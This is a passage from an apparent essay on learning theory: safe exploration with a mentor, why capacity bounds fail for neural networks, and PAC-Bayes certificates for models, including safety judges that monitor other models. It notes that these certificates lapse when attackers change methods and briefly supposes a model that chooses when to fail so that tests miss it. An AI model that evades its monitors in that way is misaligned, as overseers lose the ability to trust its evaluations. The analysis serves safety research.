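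A simplified version works well on the drug example. Suppose a doctor never gives a drug that does permanent harm, and each day has a 10 percent chance of giving the new drug if it cures. The program lets the doctor decide for 44 days. If the doctor hasn't used the new drug by then, the program stays with the current one. If the new drug harms, the program loses nothing. If it cures, the program loses about 4.5 on average by waiting, and another 4.6 on average from the 1 percent chance that the doctor never tries the drug in those 44 days. With the doctor's help, the worst-case regret falls from 250 to about 9.

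Kosoy's general theorem uses discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, so the learner has an effective horizon H instead of a fixed end. With suitable settings, regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). At an effective horizon of 100 million steps, that means 100 delegations and a regret of about a million, ignoring other factors. Those factors are large, because the regret bound also grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. If there are 1,000 hypotheses and the bound's unspecified constant is about 1, the horizon would have to exceed 10^18 steps for the bound to be informative. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

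### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell dropped the requirement of a finite list of worlds. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of survival. They require the learner's total extra risk over the mentor's to go to zero as the horizon grows, while an ordinary regret bound requires only the average per step to go to zero.

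They assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor approved an action for one input, the risk of that action for another input exceeds the risk of the mentor's choice there by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

Even so, their first theorem shows that for any learner that asks on a vanishing share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the learner asks so rarely that it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, so half a million of them reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about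 four in a million.

The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension and that inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary chooses the inputs freely, the theorem uses a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension. To limit the number of errors, the algorithm runs Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each policy and shifts weight away from those that disagree with the mentor. To limit how dangerous each error can be, the algorithm asks the mentor for help if the current input is too far from every input where the mentor chose the proposed action.

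The paper ended with an open problem: could a learner also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking less and less often? In 2025 Plaut and colleagues gave a positive answer under similar assumptions. They split regret into the cost of reaching worse states than the mentor would and the cost of acting worse in the states reached. A learner that avoids catastrophe well enough keeps both small. Regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the learner asks would be:

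| Dimensions n | Share after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 20 | 72% | 10^84 |

This is the curse of dimensionality that Stone found in regression. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build. The paper states that the method isn't ready for practical use, and suggests that some initial examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

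*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain instead. The learner's regret grows more slowly than T when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, though the bound again depends exponentially on the dimension. Because safety now comes from abstaining, the result would not help a program that has to act, such as one controlling a car in traffic.

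### Impossibility or neglect

All these guarantees rely on information that trial and error cannot safely provide: a safe starting point, a reliable model of what is dangerous, a harmless way to abstain, or a helper who already knows how to avoid disaster. A hospital can often supply this information, since doctors are present and standard doses are well understood. Supplying it is harder for a task that no person can do safely. Cohen and Hutter also warn that a mentor who would never accidentally cause a disaster may still fail to recognize when a sequence of someone else's actions leads to one.

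The trap example shows that the UCRL2 guarantee cannot be extended to every environment. But this impossibility doesn't fully explain why theorists paid so little attention to the inputs that would make the problem solvable. PAC learning is also impossible without a restriction on the hypothesis class, and theorists adopted that restriction and built a field on it. According to Kosoy, a 1997 paper had already described the setting in which a learner asks for help, but in 2019 she knew of no earlier regret bound for it. Meanwhile, several papers had refined the UCRL2 bound for environments without traps. Kosoy may have missed an earlier result, and the learning theory community was not closed to the subject, since COLT published Cohen and Hutter's paper. Still, the gap of more than twenty years suggests some neglect.

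Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that the obstacle may have been how to model learning about an action without trying it. A finite diameter avoids that difficulty and requires no assumptions about a human helper. The speed of later progress supports their explanation. Once they had stated the problem in terms of regret and the number of questions put to the helper, a first solution took about a year and relied largely on tools that learning theorists already had.

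## Experiments that tested capacity bounds on neural networks

From 2016 onwards, experiments on neural networks undermined the claim that theorists understood prediction when the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This case is easier than the one in which mistakes are permanent, where regret bounds fail. The experiments tested capacity bounds, which use the richness of the hypothesis class to limit how far a predictor's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data.

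### What a capacity bound predicts

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple operations controlled by numbers called weights. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a few examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss on them.

Suppose a network has 10 million weights of 32 bits each and trains on 50,000 images. The weights have 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 222 million. For a finite class in which no hypothesis need be perfect, the earlier formula for sample size gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

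gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

With these numbers the right-hand side is 47, or 4,700 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100 percent, so the bound is vacuous. Getting it below 100 points would take 111 million images, and getting it below 10 points would take 11 billion. With 50,000 images, cutting each weight to a single bit still leaves a bound of 830 points. The bound becomes informative only if the whole network fits into about 144,000 bits, or one bit for every 69 weights.

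A better distribution-free proof would not help much. If the VC dimension is as large as the number of weights, the no-free-lunch argument behind the 1989 theorem shows that for some labeling rule, the learner's expected error on a two-class problem is at least 49.75 percent. Yet real networks of this kind classify most new images correctly, so their success must depend on something that worst-case analysis leaves out, such as the structure of real images or the particular weights that SGD finds.

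### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran a simple test. They took standard image data sets, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing the settings. Nothing in the images could now predict the labels, so learning was impossible. The networks fitted the labels anyway:

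| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (2017) reports experiments that trained neural networks on randomly labelled images from CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes). The networks fitted the random labels, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

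A hospital could run the same test by randomly shuffling the correct decisions among its past patients and training a network on the shuffled records. A large enough network would reproduce every shuffled decision, so a perfect record on past patients would not be evidence that a network will decide correctly for new ones.

The networks had more than enough capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2m + k weights can fit any labels on m inputs of k numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, that is 102,352 weights. The network in the table had 1.65 million.

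The two CIFAR-10 runs share a hypothesis class, a sample size and a training procedure, so any bound that depends only on these must have the same value for both. To be valid for random labels, the bound must allow a gap of 90 percentage points, so it cannot explain the gap of 14 points on the true labels. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension and on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels and so is close to what the experiment measured. It also rules out explanations based on uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the result, whatever the labels are.

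Another candidate was regularization, a set of techniques that discourage complicated fits. Regularizers raised test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80 percent to 77.84 percent, but even the lower figure is about 600 times better than guessing. With two common regularizers on, the ImageNet network still fit 91 percent of random labels. However, AlexNet, a smaller network, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when one of these regularizers was on.

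### Bounds that grow with more data

The remaining option was a bound that depends on the weights found by training, which differ between true and random labels. Several groups proved such bounds. In a typical one, the numerator multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers (the most each layer can stretch its input) by a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The denominator contains √m, where m is the number of training examples, and the margin by which the network classifies those examples correctly.

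Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how uniform convergence bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99 percent of the training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly like m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further when there was more data to fit. With 16 times as many examples, the test error would fall to less than a third while the bounds grew more than sixfold. Older bounds based on counting weights were also vacuous, but they shrank like 1/√m. The growth was strongest when SGD used one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

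They then proved that the trouble can lie in uniform convergence itself, the tool that Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced. Their example is a linear classifier, which a small hospital can illustrate. Each of 1,000 patients has one informative measurement, equal to +0.063 for urgent patients and −0.063 for the rest, and a million irrelevant ones that are pure noise. The classifier adds up the records of urgent patients, subtracts the others, and uses the result as its weights. With noise of the strength that Nagarajan and Kolter chose:

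1. For a new patient, the informative measurement contributes 4 points towards the right answer. The noise contributes a random amount, typically about 1 point either way, so the error rate is only about 0.004 percent.
2. For an old patient, the noise contributes about 32 points towards the right answer, because that patient's own noise is part of the weights.
3. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every old record. The noise contributes −32 points, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all 1,000 patients wrong.
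4. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed records are exactly as probable a data set as the originals.

Uniform convergence requires every hypothesis in the class H to have about the same error on the sample as on the population, for all data sets except a small fraction δ. Each learned classifier has its own reversed data set, and there are too many of these to fit within the excluded fraction. The bound must therefore be close to 100 percent, even if H contains only the classifiers that this learner actually produces, all of which have tiny error on new patients.

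This is consistent with the older theorems. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain how one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem also has a gap, because its classifier does badly on a sample and well on the population, whereas a hospital worries about a classifier that does well on the sample and badly on the population. They concede that a purely one-sided bound would escape their argument, though they show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds do not.

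They found the same behaviour in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every one. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but full of tiny irregularities. These hardly affect average error, though an adversary allowed to alter inputs could exploit them.

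### Ranking thousands of networks

Even a vacuous bound might correctly predict which of two networks will generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) by training more than 10,000 networks and computing about 40 complexity measures for each. The main experiment varied seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, with three values for each, for a total of 2,187 networks. They scored each measure by a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure is always higher for the network with the larger generalization gap and −1 if it is always lower for that network.

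| Measure | Correlation with the true gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 |
| True gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 |

The spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23 percent of pairs of networks correctly, which is worse than chance. VC dimension failed because deeper networks had higher VC dimension but smaller gaps between training and test error. The best measures were based on sharpness, meaning how small a change to the weights causes the network to start making errors on its training data. The adjusted version of this measure ordered about 74 percent of pairs correctly.

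*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages hide failures, because a theory that predicts the effect of depth well and the effect of width badly can still have a respectable average. It compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, such as two layers against three, and judged each of 24 measures by its worst result. For at least one such change, every measure predicted the wrong direction every time, though the change was not necessarily the same for each measure.

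That standard is severe, since a measure fails if it has one bad case among thousands. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data, and some were reliable across 90 percent of cases on one of the two data sets. Changes in width were hard to judge because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. The paper still exposed failures that the averages had concealed, but it applied the worst-case standard to the theories, and the quantity they had to predict was still an average error.

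### A limit on all such formulas

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proved that no generalization measure based only on the training data, the learned hypothesis and the hypothesis class can be accurate for every algorithm and every distribution when the class is rich compared with the data.

Suppose a class of hypotheses can label 10 million equally likely inputs in every possible way, and a learner picks a hypothesis h from the class that fits the labels of 50,000 of them. If the learner always picks h when it fits, and h happens to be the true labelling, its error is zero. If the learner instead picked h at random from all the hypotheses that fit, h is probably wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. A formula that uses only the data and h must give the same error estimate in both cases, so it must be off by at least about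 25 percentage points in one of them.

A bound may also take the algorithm into account, but Gastpar and colleagues found that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of rules well enough, no bound for it can be tight across all distributions. One such family is the parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd. Gastpar and colleagues stress that a particular bound may still be tight for a particular algorithm and distribution, and they recommend studying such combinations. They also acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their theorem covers.

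Anyone can still measure a network's average error. A hospital that keeps 10,000 past cases out of training can estimate the error rate of any finished network to within 1.4 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however many weights the network has. The capacity bounds were also supposed to explain why the network works and help people build the next one.

### Replies from theorists

Some of the surprise came from treating VC dimension as the whole of learning theory. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a 1998 theorem by Peter Bartlett that bounds the error of some neural networks by the size of their weights, regardless of how many there are, though it does not cover the type of network tested in their paper. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simpler precedent, the support vector machine, which chooses the linear boundary with the widest margin. Adding measurements to each example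 without changing that margin makes the VC bound worse, but not a bound based on the margin.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that existing frameworks can explain the findings through soft inductive biases. A learner with such a bias keeps a very flexible hypothesis class but prefers simpler hypotheses among those that fit the data. On this view, a network fits random labels in a complicated way because no simple fit exists, while true labels allow a simple one. The argument is plausible, and some PAC-Bayes bounds do give informative numbers for trained networks. But it also implies that the size of the class, the main quantity in the founding theorems, is the wrong thing to measure.

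Other theorists studied why a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and fits a linear rule to p independent, normally distributed measurements of equal strength. If several rules fit perfectly, it picks the one with the smallest weights. With noise of variance 1, the expected squared error caused by noise is p/(99 − p) when p is below 99 and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101:

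| Measurements p | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Error from noise rises until the rule can just fit the data, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. But in this example, with 1,000 measurements the rule also misses 90 percent of the real signal. Work on benign overfitting identifies when a learner can avoid losing the signal this way. Roughly, the signal has to lie in a few strong directions while many weak ones absorb the noise, which is also how Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier succeeds.

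Theorists obtained these results by adapting the theory, which required assumptions about the distribution. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) treats the classical bounds as valid but sometimes numerically loose, and holds that no single classical framework explains deep learning's success.

### From worst-case theorems to average-case prediction

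Simon, Kunin and colleagues made a larger break with the classical programme in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026). They argue that the subject is turning from a mathematical study of what is possible into a science that predicts what networks do. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. It studies how training unfolds, describes aggregate quantities, and gives accurate predictions of average behaviour priority over rigorous worst-case bounds.

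Their evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits in which a network becomes infinitely wide or deep, and scaling laws, which are simple formulas for how performance improves with size and data. The m^(−0.43) curve for handwritten digits shows why scaling laws are appealing, since anyone who measured it on small data sets could have predicted the error on larger ones far better than any of the theorems did.

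They claim that a mature theory should help with safety in three ways. It should provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work. It should help governments regulate AI, which is difficult when nobody can clearly describe the technology. And it should support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. All three are hopes for a future theory. Interpretability seems the most promising route, because understanding how a network works internally could reveal a dangerous rule that no test case had triggered.

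Focusing on aggregates is less promising for studying rare failures, because an average can hide them even when a formula predicts that average accurately. But safety researchers lose little by giving up the classical worst-case bounds, which also limited only an average.

The paper met considerable scepticism. *Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about it, reports pessimism about deep learning theory among AI developers, academics and most independent safety researchers. Its author also wrote that the random-label experiments had arguably killed classical deep learning theory, meaning the attempt to explain neural networks with generalization bounds, and that Nagarajan and Kolter had finished it off. The author partly relented within days, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after finding parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks more interesting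 than expected. This change of mind did not extend to generalization bounds.

### The question the bounds were meant to answer

The capacity bounds did not answer the field's own question of how far average error on new data exceeds average error on training data. Whether that was the right question is a separate issue, because even a bound that answered it would not have ruled out the lethal triage rule.

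Critics of the bounds mostly kept the same focus on average error. Nagarajan and Kolter list five properties that a good bound should have, including a small value and the right dependence on the amount of data, and all five concern average error. Dziugaite and colleagues define risk as the probability of error after "ignoring important considerations such as fairness, robustness, etc." Jiang and colleagues mention guarantees for safety-critical uses as one benefit of understanding generalization, but they measured average accuracy on small photographs and house numbers. Jesse Hoogland did criticize the choice of question in a series of posts, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, arguing that classical theory "aims for the wrong objectives" and makes the wrong assumptions.

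This persistence is some evidence that tractability does not fully explain the field's emphasis. If theorists had studied average error only because they could prove results about it, they would have had less reason to continue once the proofs stopped giving useful numbers for the most important systems. Many instead looked for new ways to answer the same question, as one would expect if they had inherited it as the definition of their subject. The evidence is weak, because it comes from papers on generalization, which would naturally pursue that question, and because the success of neural networks was a real scientific puzzle. The subject has also widened since, and Zhao's monograph has chapters on adversarial robustness, distribution shift and learning from human preferences as well as generalization bounds.

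## PAC-Bayes bounds computed for trained networks

Some generalization bounds give informative numbers for large neural networks. The ones discussed here come from PAC-Bayes theory, which goes back to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s. A PAC-Bayes bound is lower for hypotheses that had a high probability before anyone saw the data. It can therefore be low for a network that fits true labels and high for one of the same design that fits random labels, whereas a bound based on capacity alone cannot differ between the two.

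### The theorem and a worked example

Before looking at any cases, the hospital chooses a probability distribution P over predictors, called the prior. It then trains on n cases by whatever method it likes and ends up with a second distribution, Q. To classify a patient, the program draws a predictor at random from Q, though Q may also put all its probability on one predictor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured evidence in Le Cam's two-point argument, here measures how far training has moved Q away from P:

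KL(Q‖P) = E[ln(Q(h)/P(h))], with h drawn from Q.

The KL divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The theorem holds for any prior P that doesn't depend on the training data, even an incorrect one, and a poor choice only makes the bound larger.

If Q is a single predictor h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). For the triage program with twenty switches, an even prior gives every combination a divergence of 13.86, the same as the ln|H| term in the first PAC bound. The hospital could instead give half of the prior to the combination that matches its current protocol. If that combination turned out to work, its divergence would be only 0.69, while every other combination would have a divergence of 14.56.

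Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, state the theorem in a form due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger. Let r̂ be the average error of Q on the training data and r its average error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl(r̂‖r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The bound on the error is the largest r that satisfies the inequality, which a computer finds numerically. Since kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)², a simpler and looser version follows:

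r ≤ r̂ + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

Take n = 60,000, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05. Then ln(n/δ) is 14.0, and the right-hand side of the kl form is 5,014/59,999, or 0.0836. Half of that is 0.0418, whose square root is 0.204. The error on new data therefore exceeds the training error by at most about 0.20. Nearly all of this comes from the 5,000 nats and very little from the demand for 95 percent confidence. The kl form is much tighter when training errors are rare:

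| Training error | Ceiling from the square-root form | Ceiling from the kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.4% | 8.0% |
| 3% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 30.4% | 26.4% |

### Networks with more weights than examples

Dziugaite and Roy applied the theorem to networks that separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights and were trained on 55,000 images. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy replaced each weight with a bell curve around its trained value. They then ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent to find centres and widths that made the bound small. If many nearby settings classify almost as well as the trained one, the curves can be wide, which brings Q closer to the prior. They centred the prior on the random weights that training started from. Those weights don't depend on the data, so their random values don't increase the bound.

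| Network and labels | Weights | Test error | KL (nats) | Ceiling on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2.4 million | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The networks in the first and last rows have the same design, but the one trained on random labels has a divergence about 39 times as large. Using five times as many weights raises the error bound only from 16 to 22 percent. These results were progress on the puzzle of random labels, because the best known upper bound on the VC dimension of even the smallest of these networks was 26 million.

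The bounds on error were still five to seven times higher than the roughly 3 percent that Dziugaite and Roy could establish with a held-out test. They also apply to a randomized network, which draws new weights each time it classifies an image. The randomized version of a network with one layer of 600 units made nearly twice as many test errors as the original.

### Short descriptions

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, built the prior from a compression scheme. They fixed a way of encoding predictors as strings of bits and gave a predictor with an L-bit code a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), with a small correction for the choice of L. The divergence for a single compressed network is then at most L·ln 2 plus that correction. The 5,000 nats in the worked example correspond to about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, less than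 half a page of plain text. A network with millions of weights can get a bound that good only if its behaviour can be described very briefly.

Zhou and colleagues compressed standard image classifiers with existing tools and obtained the first informative bound for a realistic network on ImageNet. They shortened the networks' descriptions further by adding noise to the remaining weights, since the weights of a network that tolerates noise can be recorded less precisely. They also proved that the more a learner overfits, the more bits it takes on average to describe what it has learned. In their experiments, networks that overfitted more were also harder to compress.

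Language models are far too large to describe in a few thousand bits. But if the hospital adapts an existing model, that model can be part of the prior, and only the change to its weights needs describing. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) recount in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* how Sanae Lotfi and colleagues brought compression bounds to language models in 2024 by training them in specially compressible forms. Those bounds concerned how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Lotfi and colleagues first treated each document as a data point and later each token, which gives a far larger n.

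More recent bounds cover tasks closer to actual use. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a model with 4 billion weights trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They trained a "teacher" in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting far fewer numbers, and rounded those numbers to five possible values. The description of the change to the model shrank by a factor of about 15,000, and the student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy.

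A language model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and this randomness adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues treated each answer as a fixed function of the question and of random numbers drawn in advance, and sampled 64 answers per question. This made the error from randomness negligible, so the remaining error came mostly from the limited number of questions. At 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the student's measured accuracy, and above the original model's in all four subject areas.

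*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes theory to choosing a prompt rather than changing the weights. The bound can still be vacuous when data are scarce and the prior is uninformative, because there are so many possible prompts.

### A certificate for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues applied the method to a safety task. Developers use "judge" models to decide whether another model's answer to a prompt is safe, and the certificate limits how often a judge is wrong. Lamb and colleagues adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to four sets of labeled examples. Their most compact method learns as little as one number per layer, stores it in two bits, and uses a single 16-bit scale for all layers. For a judge with 32 layers the whole change takes 80 bits, plus some bookkeeping. With this method they obtained:

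| Data set | Examples | Test error of the five judges | Certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, had lower test errors on BeaverTails, at about 14 percent. But its changes to the model took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe on that data set, and its certificates were vacuous on every data set. Developers who want a certificate therefore have to accept a somewhat less accurate judge.

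On BeaverTails, the best certificate is only 0.7 percentage points above the judge's test error, so the bound is tight in the sense theorists wanted. But the error rate itself is high. The judge is wrong in about one case in six, so a hospital should not rely on the judge alone.

With 95 percent confidence over the choice of examples, the certificate bounds the judge's average loss on further examples from the same source. For these judges, that means the same mix of prompts, answered by the same model with the same settings and instructions. The mix may include attacks, and Egida consists of attempts to get past a model's safety training. But if attackers later change their methods, the certificate no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues state the same limitation for their bounds. They add that with labeled examples from a new population, the compression term drops out, leaving an ordinary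 held-out test of a finished model.

The certificate also measures agreement with the labels. If the people who labeled the examples consistently overlooked some kind of harm, a judge that missed it too would score well. The basic version counts false alarms and missed dangers as equal errors.

### The lowest failure rate a bound can certify

The best possible PAC-Bayes certificate from 60,000 cases requires a predictor that makes no errors on them and a divergence of zero. Zero divergence means that training changed nothing, so the hospital had specified the predictor completely in advance. Lamb and colleagues use a refined version of the theorem in which ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)/n replaces the confidence term. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 8.85/60,000, so the certified failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. In the version that Dziugaite and Roy used, it is about 2.3 in 10,000.

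The lethal triage rule from the beginning, which sends away every patient with a condition that affects one in 10,000, has an error rate below this floor, so even a perfect certificate could not exclude it. A language model that answered a billion queries a day could fail on nearly 150,000 of them and still satisfy the bound.

A plain held-out test does better. If a finished predictor makes no errors on n new cases, its error rate is below about ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For 60,000 cases that is 0.5 in 10,000. To certify a failure rate below one in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, the hospital would need roughly this many cases without a single error:

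| Method | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| Held-out test | 30,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, zero divergence | 91,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, 80-bit description | 700,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, 5,000 nats | 50 million |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the PAC-Bayes proof, and a better theorem might reduce it. The 30,000 is much harder to reduce. A predictor that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 random cases without failing, and if it does, those cases can't distinguish it from a perfect one. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same calculation gives 3 billion cases. This supports the explanation from tractability, because theorists who rely only on random samples cannot prove much about very rare failures, even if they care about them.

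With a loss that encodes harm, a fatal delay would count for more than a needless consultation, but the lowest average loss the hospital could certify would stay the same. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, so the hospital would give a fatal delay a loss of 1 and a needless consultation a loss of, say, 0.001. With 60,000 cases, the lowest average loss it could certify would still be 0.00015, which allows up to 1.5 fatal delays per 10,000 patients.

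When the dangerous cases are known, such a loss can be put to better use. Suppose several hospitals pool 10,000 records of patients with the lethal condition, and the program sends all of these patients to a doctor. This held-out test certifies that the program misses at most 3 in 10,000 such patients. Since the condition affects one person in 10,000, the overall rate of fatal misses is at most 3 in 100 million. A certified judge could reduce rare failures in a similar way if its developers had enough examples of the dangerous answers it needs to catch. Both arguments require future dangerous cases to resemble the collected ones, which would be a poor assumption for a model that chose when to fail.

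### What the bounds add to a held-out test

Judged only on numerical accuracy, a held-out test is usually better than a PAC-Bayes bound. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds on the true risk of neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

The main practical advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the hospital can use every labeled case for both training and the certificate. Lamb and colleagues measured this advantage by setting aside between 0.1 and 50 percent of their examples for a held-out test. When they set aside very few, the PAC-Bayes bound was lower by up to 27 percentage points. The held-out test began to give the tighter bound at around 10 percent for the two small data sets and at 1 percent for Aegis. For Egida, about 80 held-out examples gave a better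 guarantee than all 792 in a PAC-Bayes bound, so PAC-Bayes has an advantage only where even 80 examples are hard to spare.

Choosing a model by its certificate can also mean choosing a less accurate one. For one of the judges on Egida, the version with the lowest certified error ceiling, 39 percent, had a test error of 20 percent. The version that did best on a held-out sample had a test error of 17 percent but a ceiling of 57 percent. A hospital would presumably prefer the second version if it could confirm the lower error with a separate test.

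The stronger defence of the bounds is that they help explain why networks generalize. A held-out test gives the same guarantee to two networks with the same test score, even if one needs a thousand times as many bits to describe. It therefore reveals nothing about why either works. Zhou and colleagues say openly that the purpose of such bounds is not to measure the error but to provide evidence that some property, in their case compressibility, matters for generalization. The evidence is fairly good. Compressed size separates networks that learned true labels from networks that memorized random ones, and across the five judges it tracked the certificates more closely than the size of the original model did. (The second finding is partly built in, because the formula for the certificate contains the compressed size.)

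An explanation of this kind could eventually matter for safety if it showed which training methods produce predictors that keep working on unfamiliar inputs. So far it explains average error on familiar inputs. A disastrous rule, such as "tell every patient with this condition to wait", can still be described in very few bits.

The examples changed from handwritten digits in 2017 to photographs in 2018 and safety judges in 2026, while the theorem stayed nearly the same. It applies to any bounded loss, so theorists could have computed such bounds for safety tasks much earlier, at least for small models. They did so only once developers were using judges to monitor other models, which fits the explanation that attention follows capability with a lag, though a handful of papers is weak evidence about a whole field.

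## Publication incentives and the taste for theorems

Theorists build careers on papers, and referees decide which papers appear. If referees can recognize a sharp theorem more reliably than an important question, theorists have a reason to produce sharp theorems whatever they privately care about. Many researchers, including some prominent theorists, believe this, but the evidence is suggestive and indirect, and none of it identifies a cause. Counts of papers show what a field publishes but not why. Experiments can show what sways a reader or referee, but the ones described here did not single out learning theorists. Conference rules and insiders' complaints bear most directly on the subject but are the least systematic evidence.

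### What influential papers promote

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every property presented as desirable in research.

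| Feature | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Promotes performance | 96% |
| Promotes generalization | 89% |
| Promotes building on past work | 88% |
| Promotes quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Promotes efficiency | 84% |
| Promotes novelty | 77% |
| Mentions any societal need | 32% |
| Mentions any possible negative impact | 2% |

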